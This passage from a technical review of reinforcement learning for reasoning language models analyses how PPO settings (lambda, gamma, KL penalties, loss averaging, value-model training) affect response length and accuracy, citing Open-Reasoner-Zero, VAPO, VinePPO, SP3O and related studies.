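| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 1.0 | 31.0 | 12.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 3.5 | 58.0 | 16.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 17.9 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The 1.1-point lead on AIME is a third of one problem, so the two 32B models are effectively tied. Hu and colleagues needed about a tenth as many steps, 1,100 on the full training set and 100 on the 13,000 problems the model found hardest. But steps are a poor measure of effort when batch sizes differ. At 8,192 responses per step, 1,200 steps come to almost 10 million responses.

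The same caution applies to the comparison with ByteDance's *VAPO*. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that VAPO had reached only about 60% of Open-Reasoner-Zero's score after the same number of iterations. But ByteDance counts policy updates, and its settings suggest 512 responses per update, a sixteenth as many as in an Open-Reasoner-Zero iteration. If so, VAPO used about 2.6 million responses over 5,000 updates to reach 60 on AIME.

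A base model starts with fairly short responses, so it has less to lose from a length collapse than ByteDance's model, which had already learned to reason at length. Hu and colleagues also applied the same settings to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is closer to ByteDance's model because it had learned long reasoning from R1's outputs. After 300 steps, its score had risen from 69.7 to 75.2 on AIME 2024 and from 49.1 to 60.0 on AIME 2025. They don't report its response lengths, but a collapse into unreasoned answers would hardly have raised those scores.

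### Lambda and gamma

Hu and colleagues then changed individual settings in runs of about 200 steps. With lambda at 0.95, reward rose much more slowly than at 1, and response length collapsed instead of growing. Their formulas use the same lambda for the policy's advantages and the value model's targets, so this comparison appears to change both.

The collapse at 0.95 is informative because this value model did not come from a reward model. ByteDance's first fault, the low scores for unfinished text, can't explain it. A simpler error could. Suppose the value model has learned nothing yet and predicts 0 everywhere. Each TD error is then just the token's reward, and the advantage becomes

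$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t} R .$$

With lambda at 0.95, a token 20 tokens before the end of a correct response gets an advantage of 0.36, and one 200 tokens before the end gets 0.00004. The policy gets more credit for words that bring the end closer. This distortion should disappear as the value model learns, but value targets computed with the same lambda carry the final reward back slowly. This is an inference from the algebra, since Hu and colleagues did not examine the value model's errors in the 0.95 run.

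A gamma of 0.95 would give the same advantages in this example, but for a different reason. Lowering lambda changes only how training estimates the advantage, and an accurate value model removes the distortion. Lowering gamma changes the objective, because a correct answer is worth less the later it arrives. In the earlier example, writing "Wait" and checking for 1,000 tokens raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7. With gamma at 0.999, the delay multiplies the reward by 0.37, so the expected reward is about 0.26 for checking and 0.5 for answering at once. Gamma would have to be above roughly 0.9997 for checking to have the higher expected reward.

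Hu and colleagues also say that a lower gamma leads the model to stop early to get its reward sooner. They present this as a lesson from their experiments, but the July 2025 version of the paper has no training curves for gamma, so the arithmetic supports the claim better than the reported data do.

### KL in the reward, in the loss, and absent

Hu and colleagues compared three 7B runs: one with a KL penalty in the reward, one with it in the loss, and one without it. The run without the penalty had the best reward, stability and growth in length. Both forms of the penalty slowed training.

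That is consistent with a KL penalty holding back response length, but it does not show that the penalty does so by penalising length itself. Only KL in the reward penalises a token for the drift of all the tokens after it, yet KL in the loss also slowed training. A penalty that simply keeps the policy near the base model would slow every change in the policy, including the growth in length.

The missing KL coefficients make the result harder to interpret. Average response lengths in these runs were on a scale up to about 1,200 tokens. With a drift of 0.01 nats per token, the KL penalty would subtract 0.6 from the reward of a 1,200-token response at a beta of 0.05, which is most of the value of a correct answer. At a beta of 0.001 it would subtract only 0.012, which would be hard to notice.

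These comparisons also have no error bars or repeated runs. Hu and colleagues changed one setting at a time from the final recipe, so they did not test how lambda and KL act together. They report no run with the usual RLHF combination of lambda at 0.95 and KL in the reward, and none with lambda at 0.95 for the policy and 1 for the value model.

The two settings alone are not enough for sustained growth. When Hu and colleagues replaced their training problems with the 7,500 in MATH's training set, both reward and response length levelled off early. The recipe does not seem to depend on Qwen models, however. Hu and colleagues report in the NeurIPS version of the paper that it also works on other model families and other kinds of problem with no change to the algorithm.

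### What the value model contributed

Hu and colleagues attribute the stability of their PPO training to the value model. In a 7B comparison, GRPO's reward became erratic after about 240 steps, and soon nearly every response repeated itself until it hit the length limit. PPO stayed stable over the 400 steps shown.

Open-Reasoner-Zero examines how the value model treats repetition. In one response, the policy correctly works out an expected number of card pairs as 1352/51, then writes the same fraction over and over. The value model gives lower values to such loops than to coherent text. In most training steps, PPO's average advantage over all tokens after a response starts repeating itself was also more negative than the average GRPO would have assigned to the same tokens. The paper concludes that the value model penalises repetition more precisely than GRPO does.

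The two findings fit together less well than they seem to, because the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$ and a lower prediction raises it. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, but only 10% of the time once it is in a loop. GRPO's baseline is 0.5, so tokens in the loop have an average advantage of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 before any rescaling. A perfect value model predicts 0.1 in the loop, so the average advantage there is zero. The tokens that led into the loop get the negative average advantage instead, because the prediction was still high at that point.

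A clearly negative average advantage inside the loops therefore suggests that the value model still predicted too much reward there, even if it predicted less than for coherent text. Rescaling may also explain some of the gap between PPO and GRPO, because PPO's advantages were rescaled across the whole batch and GRPO's within each group, and GRPO gives every token zero advantage when all 64 responses in a group fail. So PPO's more negative average is not evidence that it assigned credit accurately.

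A more general reason for doubt is that at lambda = 1 the value model is only a baseline, and replacing one baseline with another leaves the expected update unchanged. The value model can make training less noisy, which may help a lot, but on average it can't discourage repetition more than a group mean does. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts and could have contributed to its breakdown.

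Explained variance would have been more informative because, as Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique*, at lambda = 1 it directly measures how much noise the value model removes. Hu and colleagues don't report it. Their final accuracy gives no sign that the value model helped much. Their model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, and they scored the released model from DAPO, which has no value model, at 48.3. The experiment is good evidence that PPO with a value model need not collapse on long reasoning, but it is not evidence that the value model identified which steps were good.

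### Why ByteDance preferred a lower lambda

Yuan and colleagues' policy scored about 12 points lower on AIME at lambda = 1 than at 0.95 or 0.99. Hu and colleagues, however, got better results at 1 than at 0.95, as did DeepSeek in the test reported in *DeepSeek-R1*. Another project, Logic-RL, also succeeded with lambda = 1. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that Logic-RL's PPO runs clearly beat GRPO in accuracy and reward.

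Much of the conflict goes away when we compare what each paper varied. Yuan and colleagues kept the value model's lambda at 1 throughout and varied only the policy's, while Hu and colleagues seem to have lowered both. Quite possibly, a lambda of 0.95 is harmful in the value targets and useful in the policy's advantages, in which case both results are right.

How the value model is initialised probably matters too, because its errors carry over to the policy when lambda is below 1. Yuan and colleagues pretrained their value model, while Hu and colleagues started theirs with a random output layer.

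Yuan and colleagues attribute ByteDance's poor results with lambda = 1 to extra noise in the advantages. Hu and colleagues accept that this noise exists but argue that large amounts of data average it out. The VC-PPO paper gives no batch size, so the ByteDance batch figures below come from the basic PPO setup in *VAPO*, by the same group.

| Setting | Hu and colleagues | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
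| Prompts per batch | 128 | 8,192 |
| Responses per prompt | 64 | 1 |
| Policy updates per batch | 1 | 16 |
| Responses per policy update | 8,192 | 512 |

Both groups collected 8,192 responses at a time, so the total batch size can't explain the difference. But Hu and colleagues averaged each update over 16 times as many responses, which makes it about a quarter as noisy if the responses are independent. ByteDance took 16 noisier steps for every step Hu and colleagues took, at the same policy learning rate of one millionth. The extra noise in each update is probably the main reason for the difference, though no experiment has isolated it.

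The repeated updates may also do harm because, after the first one, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. Noise in the advantages can then push token probabilities into the range where clipping matters. Qi and colleagues saw a collapse with four updates per batch at lambda = 1, which makes this credible, but they used a small model and few problems.

Sampling each prompt many times probably matters less, though it lets successes and failures on the same problem offset each other. When ByteDance cut the number of responses per prompt from 16 to one and kept the total number of responses the same, VAPO's score fell by only 5 points. That run used a policy lambda below 1, where there is less noise to remove, so the loss at lambda = 1 could be larger.

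*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that at lambda = 1 noise grows in proportion to response length, and that PPO may then favour short responses whether or not they are correct. The argument assumes that training averages the loss over each response's tokens. Responses grew steadily in Open-Reasoner-Zero, which shows that any such bias can be too weak to stop them from getting longer.

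Hu and colleagues also did not test values of lambda between 0.95 and 1. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on short reasoning puzzles, with up to 8,192 tokens for prompt and response together and only 128 responses per batch. They compared a policy lambda of 1 with one of 0.999888, chosen so that about 40% of the final reward reaches the first token of a response of maximum length. The lower value gave clearly higher reward, though with only two runs per setting. Researchers who compare only 0.95 with 1 can correctly find that 1 is better but miss a better value just below 1.

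## Other parts of the training objective that lengthen or shorten responses

Open-Reasoner-Zero's responses grew longer with lambda set to 1 and no KL penalty, but other parts of the training objective also change response length. The reward and the way training averages the loss over tokens can each favour longer or shorter responses. Some of these effects also occur in GRPO, which has no value model.

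### Reward models that prefer longer answers

PPO was better known for making responses longer before researchers applied it to long reasoning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data: WebGPT (general questions, judged by people), Stack (technical questions, judged by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with machine-made preferences). Responses got longer on all three, even though the reward included a KL penalty with a coefficient (beta) of 0.04.

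The KL penalty discouraged the extra length only slightly. If the policy drifted from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token, the 130 tokens that PPO added on WebGPT would reduce the reward by about 0.05, while the reward model's average score rose by 0.70.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from length by comparing responses of similar length before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting models to the starting ones about as often as they preferred models trained with the real reward model (56% against 58% on WebGPT, and 64% against 63% on RLCD). The KL penalty held length down in these length-only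 runs. Removing it increased the average response length from 118 to 167 tokens on WebGPT and from 98 to 163 on RLCD.

They also tried several ways to stop the growth. The table gives average response lengths in tokens. A dash marks a combination with no reported result, usually because the reward failed to rise.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
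| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Beta tripled to 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Rewards rescaled using a running average | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Long responses replaced in each batch | 127 | – | – |
| Length penalty added to the reward | – | – | 72 |
| Reward model trained on length-balanced pairs | – | 148 | 82 |
| Reward model also trained on mismatched answers | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Reward model trained on low-confidence pairs | 141 | 244 | 97 |

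Tripling beta almost eliminated the growth in response length on WebGPT but made little difference on Stack and RLCD. None of the changes to PPO brought length back to where it started; only changing the reward model's data did. On Stack, balancing the preference pairs by length cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. Responses became shorter than before PPO, and simulated judges preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same balancing left the correlation at 0.62, and responses still grew. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

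### Negative rewards and longer wrong answers

A verifier that checks only the final answer does not score responses by length. But *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* argues that PPO still links length to reward when lambda is below 1. According to its first theorem, positive rewards push PPO toward shorter responses and negative rewards push it toward longer ones.

The derivation adds up the advantages of all $T$ tokens in a response. The TD error at token $k$ counts in full towards its own advantage, with weight lambda towards the advantage of the token before it, and so on back to the start. Its total weight is

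$$1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{k-1} = \frac{1-\lambda^k}{1-\lambda},$$

which at a lambda of 0.95 is close to 20 for all but the first few dozen tokens. If the value model's predictions hardly change within the response, every TD error except the last is close to zero. The last is $R - V(s_T)$, the final reward minus the final prediction, so the average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{R - V(s_T)}{T(1-\lambda)} .$$

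PPO's loss is the negative of this average. Here is what it gives for two lengths, with lambda at 0.95 and a value model that predicts 0 everywhere:

| Final reward | Length | Sum of advantages | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 500 tokens | 20 | −0.04 |
| +1 | 5,000 tokens | 20 | −0.004 |
| −1 | 500 tokens | −20 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 5,000 tokens | −20 | 0.004 |

The paper concludes that PPO favours shorter responses when the answer is correct and longer ones when it is wrong, because those responses have the lower loss.

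That conclusion doesn't follow from the losses alone, because training raises or lowers the probabilities of tokens in sampled responses rather than choosing between responses by their loss. But the advantages of individual tokens support it. If the value model predicts 0 everywhere, as in the Open-Reasoner-Zero example, words that bring the end of a correct response closer get larger positive advantages. In a wrong response, the same words get more negative advantages, so training favours writing "Wait" and continuing.

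The theorem makes two assumptions about the value model. One is that its predictions are nearly flat. If they change by up to 0.001 per token, the terms that the derivation leaves out could add up to 0.02 to the average loss. That is half the main term for the 500-token response but five times the main term for the 5,000-token one. The paper justifies flatness by saying that the network's output is bounded and continuous, but neighbouring prefixes differ by a whole token, and a token that reveals an error should change the prediction abruptly. (Value models do turn out to be rather flat in practice, as *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports.)

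The other assumption is that $R - V(s_T)$ has the same sign as the reward. According to the appendix, this holds because predictions start near zero and a penalty for moving away from the previous predictions stops them short of the true average. But such a penalty only slows the learning, because the previous predictions move as well. Once the value model predicts −0.5 for a problem that always earns −0.5, the difference is zero and the push towards longer responses stops. On problems that the policy sometimes solves, accurate predictions make the pushes from successes and failures cancel on average, unless loss averaging weights them differently. The effect of reward sign in PPO is therefore largely a value-model error that lasts only while the predictions lag behind the rewards.

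According to the theorem, the low early predictions of a value model copied from a reward model can reverse the effect. The sum of advantages is then about 20 × (final reward − early prediction). With a reward of −1 and an early prediction of −4, the sum is about +60, so even wrong answers would push responses to become shorter.

The paper's experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. In one experiment, PPO trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that the model never solved, so every response earned −0.5. Responses still grew longer, and the policy can't have learned that longer reasoning leads to more correct answers, because no answer was correct. The loss also fell as responses grew, but this is weak evidence because dividing by a larger length lowers the loss automatically.

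Training on problems that the model sometimes solved had the opposite effect. After PPO on eight MATH problems, the 1.5B model's average response length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy rose only on the benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, and fell by 1 to 3 points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks. The checkpoints were chosen partly for their short responses.

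On problems that the policy never solves, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so only the KL penalty remains in the loss. In the same paper, responses collapsed to under 80 tokens when the 1.5B model was trained with GRPO on four such problems, so a collapse does not require a value model. The paper suggests that this happens because short responses incur less KL. That can't be the whole explanation if the reference was the starting model, because the penalty's gradient is then zero until something else moves the policy away from the reference.

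### Dividing each response's loss by its length

GRPO's usual loss can also lengthen wrong answers, because it averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over the responses in the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this softens the penalty on long wrong answers by spreading the same negative advantage over more tokens.

Suppose a policy has reached a point where the result will be the same whether it stops, for a total of 500 tokens, or continues to 5,000. Other responses to the same problem turn out differently, so GRPO gives this one an advantage of −1 if it is wrong and +1 if it is correct. The next token then gets one of these weights:

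| Result | Loss | Stop at 500 tokens | Continue to 5,000 | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Summed over tokens | −1 | −1 | neither |
| Wrong | Divided by length | −0.002 | −0.0002 | continuing |
| Correct | Summed over tokens | +1 | +1 | neither |
| Correct | Divided by length | +0.002 | +0.0002 | stopping |

Each token has less weight in a longer response, including the single token where the model chooses between stopping and continuing. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* objects that the response's total weight does not shrink, because a longer response has more tokens to add up. That is true of the response as a whole, but it does not restore the weight of the token where that choice is made.

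The example assumes that the result is already settled. At the start of a response, where the group's average reward is a fair estimate of the policy's chance of success, two options with equal success rates both have an expected advantage of zero. Dividing by length then changes nothing on average, provided that each option's length doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as fairly small in GRPO, because positive and negative contributions roughly balance, but reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses at once.

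An accurate value model should weaken this effect by assigning advantages near zero to the remaining tokens once a response is bound to fail. GRPO cannot do this because its baseline is fixed throughout a response.

Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO, divides the loss by a constant instead of by the response's length, and doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, responses grew much less, and wrong answers on five benchmarks became substantially shorter. They show these results as curves and don't give average lengths. Their best-known result is 43.3% on AIME 2024, from a 7B model trained with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. That result shows that the method works,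 but not that the change in averaging raised accuracy.

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai et al., 2026) compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 58.1% with Dr. GRPO and 57.0% with GRPO. Most of the difference came from AIME 2025, where Dr. GRPO scored 50.3% and GRPO 45.4%. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, neither comparison isolates the effect of dividing by length.

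More direct evidence is limited. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO raised the average length of wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. The test used only 100 grade-school problems, and presumably few of the answers were wrong. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, as expected from the arithmetic.

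Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO codebases they checked, although PPO's objective as they write it has no such term. One of the five was TRL, which Singhal and colleagues used, so the division may have contributed to the growth in response length they saw. Their reversal on Stack suggests that the reward model mattered more.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's loss gives softer penalties to long wrong answers, so some of the growth in its responses may come from the loss and not only from its choices of lambda and beta. Its comparisons between settings are less affected, assuming that all the runs used the same loss.

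### Averaging over all tokens in the group

Many projects, including DAPO and VAPO, instead average over all tokens together. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that this links length to the sign of the advantage in another way.

Suppose a group has eight correct responses averaging 1,000 tokens and eight wrong ones averaging 3,000. The advantages are +1 and −1, so they balance if each response counts equally. If each token counts equally, the correct responses contribute 8,000 tokens and the wrong ones 24,000, so three quarters of the weight goes to making sampled tokens less likely. *EviRover* (2026) makes the same point and adds that a few extremely long responses can dominate an update.

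This imbalance is only partly the bias that Huang and colleagues call it. Liu and colleagues show that summing over tokens and dividing by a constant gives the correct policy gradient, and that sum has the same imbalance because long responses contain more decisions and so contribute more terms. The imbalance mainly makes individual updates noisier and more lopsided. Dividing by the group's actual token count does add a distortion, because that count varies with the sampled lengths.

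Their alternative, balanced aggregation, averages over tokens separately within the correct and wrong responses, then weights each average by the number of responses it covers. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Training problems | Average per response | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
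|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Averaging over all tokens did worst in three of the four cases. Its best scores during training were much closer to the others, so it did worse mostly because its scores fell late in training. To explain the differences, Huang and colleagues say that a large gap in length between wrong and correct answers favours averaging per response, while a wide overall spread of lengths favours averaging over all tokens. They say that the 7B model, which has the wider spread, does better with all-token averaging, but the table supports this only on Polaris. On DAPO-17k, all-token averaging led by just 0.2 points at its peak and then fell behind.

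Averaging per response can also make training unstable. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), this happened with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones. Training was stable with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote long reasoning and whose responses to the same problem varied less in length.

### Failed attempts tend to be longer

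Both ways of averaging matter more because wrong answers usually are longer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports average lengths in tokens for correct and wrong answers:

| Model | MATH-500, correct / wrong | AIME 2024, correct / wrong | MMLU-STEM, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
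| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

The difference in length between wrong and correct answers is smallest on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test. *U-Space* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer on all four of its benchmarks, with median lengths 1.33 to 4.79 times those of correct answers, though the two distributions overlapped a great deal.

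Response length alone can predict failure surprisingly well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, analysed 74,944 responses from eight models. If one picks a correct and a wrong response at random and guesses that the longer one is wrong, the guess will be right 76% to 97% of the time on open-ended mathematics, depending on the model and benchmark, and 52% to 80% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Models without reasoning training showed the pattern just as strongly on MATH-500, so long chains of thought are not its only source.

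Much of the correlation could come from difficulty, since hard problems lead to both longer responses and more failures. But there is also evidence that wrong responses are longer than correct ones to the same problem. Huang and colleagues found that the policy loss stayed well above zero when they averaged it over all tokens. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group of responses to a problem, so apart from the effects of clipping, the loss can be positive only if the wrong responses are longer.

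This can be true even though Yuan and colleagues cite a strong correlation between longer output and better performance on complex tasks. Training that teaches a model to check its work can raise both its accuracy and its average response length, while its longest responses are still the ones where it is struggling.

A value model could therefore learn to use length as a proxy for failure. The prefix shows how long the response already is, and perhaps how much is still to come. *Length Value Model* (2026) treats this remaining length as something a value function can predict. Predicting a lower value for a long response is often correct on average, but it causes problems when the policy chooses between stopping and checking its work.

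Suppose again that writing "Wait" and then 1,000 tokens of checking raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7. If the value model predicts 0.4 after "Wait", because responses that continue this long usually fail, the signal for "Wait" is about −0.1 at a lambda of 0.95, but +0.2, the true gain, at a lambda of 1. Training at the lower lambda would shorten responses even without a KL penalty or a badly initialised value model.

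The words in a response may help the value model less than they seem to. Althoubi found that counting words such as "wait" and "maybe" predicted wrong answers well for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but no better than chance after correcting for length. However, Lee and colleagues found that wrong responses contained recomputed numbers and contradictions more often than correct responses of similar length, so a value model could in principle predict correctness better than a token count does.

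Length is also an unreliable predictor of failure on new problems. In Althoubi's data, it predicted failure less well outside MATH-500 for all eight models, and usually lost more accuracy than any other signal he tested. A value model that relies on length could therefore give the policy inaccurate value estimates when the mix of problems changes, or when training changes the length of the policy's successful responses.

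These studies measured responses, and none tested whether a value model uses length this way. *U-Space* lengthened reasoning without adding information that should have changed the model's certainty, but the uncertainty estimates changed anyway. One could pad prefixes in the same way and compare the value model's predictions with Monte Carlo values. If the predictions fell while the policy's success rate stayed the same, the value model would be responding to length itself.

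## Value models that stay flat while the chance of success jumps

Researchers can test a value model by comparing its predictions with Monte Carlo values. The Monte Carlo value of a prefix is the average reward of many new continuations sampled from it. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reward includes no KL penalty, this average estimates the policy's chance of success from that prefix.

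When the true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate averaged over 256 continuations has a standard error of about 0.03. Checking many prefixes this closely can take millions of continuations, so researchers use this method more often to diagnose value models than to train them.

### VinePPO's measurements

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) ran this test on short responses in *VinePPO*. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, with lambda at 1, a KL penalty in the loss with a beta of 0.0001, and a limit of 1,024 tokens. They then sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step and counted the value model's prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the continuations' average reward. The share of correct predictions started low and rose to about 65%. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the value model rated the best one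 highest. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

The 65% is less impressive than it sounds, because most prefixes probably had values close to 0 or 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues' alternative to the value model averages the outcomes of nine fresh continuations, and it met the same standard 70% to 90% of the time. An average of nine outcomes is a multiple of 1/9, so it can't fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. The method could only have scored so well if few prefixes had true values near 0.5.

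This failure was not visible in the explained variance, which was between 0.7 and 0.9, a range that normally indicates a well-trained value model. Suppose that half the problems have a success rate of 0.9 and half 0.1, and that individual steps move the value up or down by 0.05. A value model that predicted only the average success rate for each problem, regardless of the response, would explain 98% of the variance, but its predictions would not show which next step is best.

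The value model's errors also grew as the reasoning went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data, so the value model can rely on memorisation, while later steps are more varied. A value model that never changed its prediction would show the same pattern. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, a constant prediction of 0.5 is right at the start and wrong by 0.5 once the outcome is determined.

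VinePPO replaced the value model's predictions with the average reward of nine continuations sampled from each reasoning step. With this change, the 7B model matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third as many training steps and two thirds of the time. The gain came partly from more accurate values and partly from a less noisy advantage. PPO computed the advantage as the final reward minus a prediction, while VinePPO used the change in the average from one reasoning step to the next, which removed the noise of relying on a single final reward.

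### Flat predictions in longer responses

In September 2026, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* reported a similar fault in longer responses and called it value flattening. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Lambda was 1, there was no KL penalty, and the value model trained for 20 batches before the policy began to learn.

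The study took 64 responses and estimated the value at every 5% of their length by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point. These Monte Carlo estimates often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, while the value model's predictions barely moved, and some moved in the wrong direction. During training, the value model got better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less and less within each response.

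If the value model's prediction stays constant through a response, every token gets the same advantage, as in GRPO. PPO then has to train a value model without assigning credit more finely.

### One outcome for every position

The study's first explanation is that the value model has the same target, the final reward $R$, at every prefix of a response. For predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

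$$\text{average of } (R - v_t)^2 \;=\; (R - \bar v)^2 + \text{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T) .$$

The first part measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response.

If a correct response has predictions of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, the squared errors are 0.36, 0.64 and 0.01, which average 0.337. This is the sum of the squared error of the mean prediction, 0.25, and the variance of the predictions, 0.087. Predicting 0.5 all three times would have reduced the loss to 0.25, even if 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 were the true chances of success. The reduction would be the same for an incorrect response.

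*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* calls the second part of the loss an implicit variance penalty. This penalty can't fully explain flat predictions, because squared error is still lowest on average when every prediction equals the true value. Variation in the predictions only adds to the loss within a single response, but over many responses it also lets the average prediction follow the outcome.

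The earlier example of a policy that catches 80% of its errors shows both effects. The true value is 0.73 just after the error, then 0.90 if the policy notices it or 0.05 if it doesn't. Here is the expected loss for a value model that makes one prediction just after the error and another after the check:

| Predictions | Distance from the outcome | Variance within the response | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
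| 0.73 both times | 0.197 | 0 | 0.197 |
| 0.73, then 0.90 or 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.029 | 0.139 |

The accurate predictions incur a variance penalty of 0.029 but reduce the other part of the loss by 0.087. The value model achieves that reduction only if it can infer from the text whether the policy detected the error. Until it learns to do so, any variation in its predictions adds to the loss, so training favours flat predictions first and accurate ones only once there is enough evidence.

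The second explanation is that neighbouring prefixes give the value model nearly the same training signal. They differ by one token, so the model represents them almost identically, and they share a target. An 8,000-token response therefore supplies 8,000 training examples but only one outcome. The study found that updates from nearby positions pointed in similar directions throughout training, and that this similarity decreased with distance. If an update that lowers the prediction after an error also lowers it just before the error, the value model will struggle to learn a sharp drop.

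The study also tested for flattening in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without falling into a hole. As the grid grew, the value model's predictions became smoother and less accurate. This shows that flattening doesn't require language or a chain of thought. It is weaker evidence for the two proposed causes, because the training settings stayed fixed while the grid grew, and a value model with too little training for a larger grid could make similar predictions.

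### Training the value model at three positions

The proposed remedy, SP3O (sparse PPO), computes the value loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, and also at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The value model still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy's update is unchanged.

Compared with PPO, SP3O reduced the squared error of the value profile within responses by 36%, 11% and 21% at those three positions. These are also the positions it trained on, so the improvement elsewhere may be smaller. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was:

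| Model | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |

PPO and GRPO scored within two points of each other on both models, as one might expect if PPO's value model was little better as a baseline than a group average.

With SP3O, the 4B model also wrote longer responses than with PPO. PPO had no KL penalty that could have shortened its responses, and at lambda = 1 an error in the value model adds noise but doesn't bias the expected update towards stopping. Suppose the policy has made an error without noticing it, and the true value is now 0.05. If the value model still predicts 0.73, every later token of a failed response gets an advantage of −0.73 instead of −0.05, and the average squared advantage is more than ten times as large. Failed responses are usually long, so this noise affects many tokens. PPO also updated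 the policy twice per batch, and in the second update, clipping can turn noise in the advantages into bias.

The evidence that SP3O works is stronger than the evidence for how it works. Its loss still includes a variance penalty, now applied to predictions at three positions instead of thousands. If the predictions change smoothly, the penalty will be about as large as before.

Reducing redundancy doesn't explain the results either. Three randomly placed positions gave an accuracy of 36.59 on the 4B model, slightly below ordinary PPO. If the study drew them uniformly, the closest two were an eighth of the response apart on average. Eight evenly spaced positions have about the same spacing, and they worked well in another test. With 16 or 64 positions, the training reward fell most of the way back to ordinary PPO's.

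SP3O also gives each response nearly equal weight, whereas PPO's value loss averaged over all tokens, so long responses had more influence. But using 64 positions also weights responses nearly equally, and it didn't help.

Training on the end of long responses seems to matter. Without the extra point at 95%, accuracy was 44.10 and the share of repetitive output rose from 1.12% to 18.33%.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, describe a related problem that arises when some projects exclude responses that hit the length limit from training. If both the policy and the value model ignore these responses, training maximises the success rate among finished responses only, so unfinished ones can become more common while the measured reward improves. Zhou and colleagues therefore exclude unfinished responses from the policy's training but not from the value model's. They also found that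 prompts with very noisy outcomes can dominate the value model's updates, so they give these prompts less weight.

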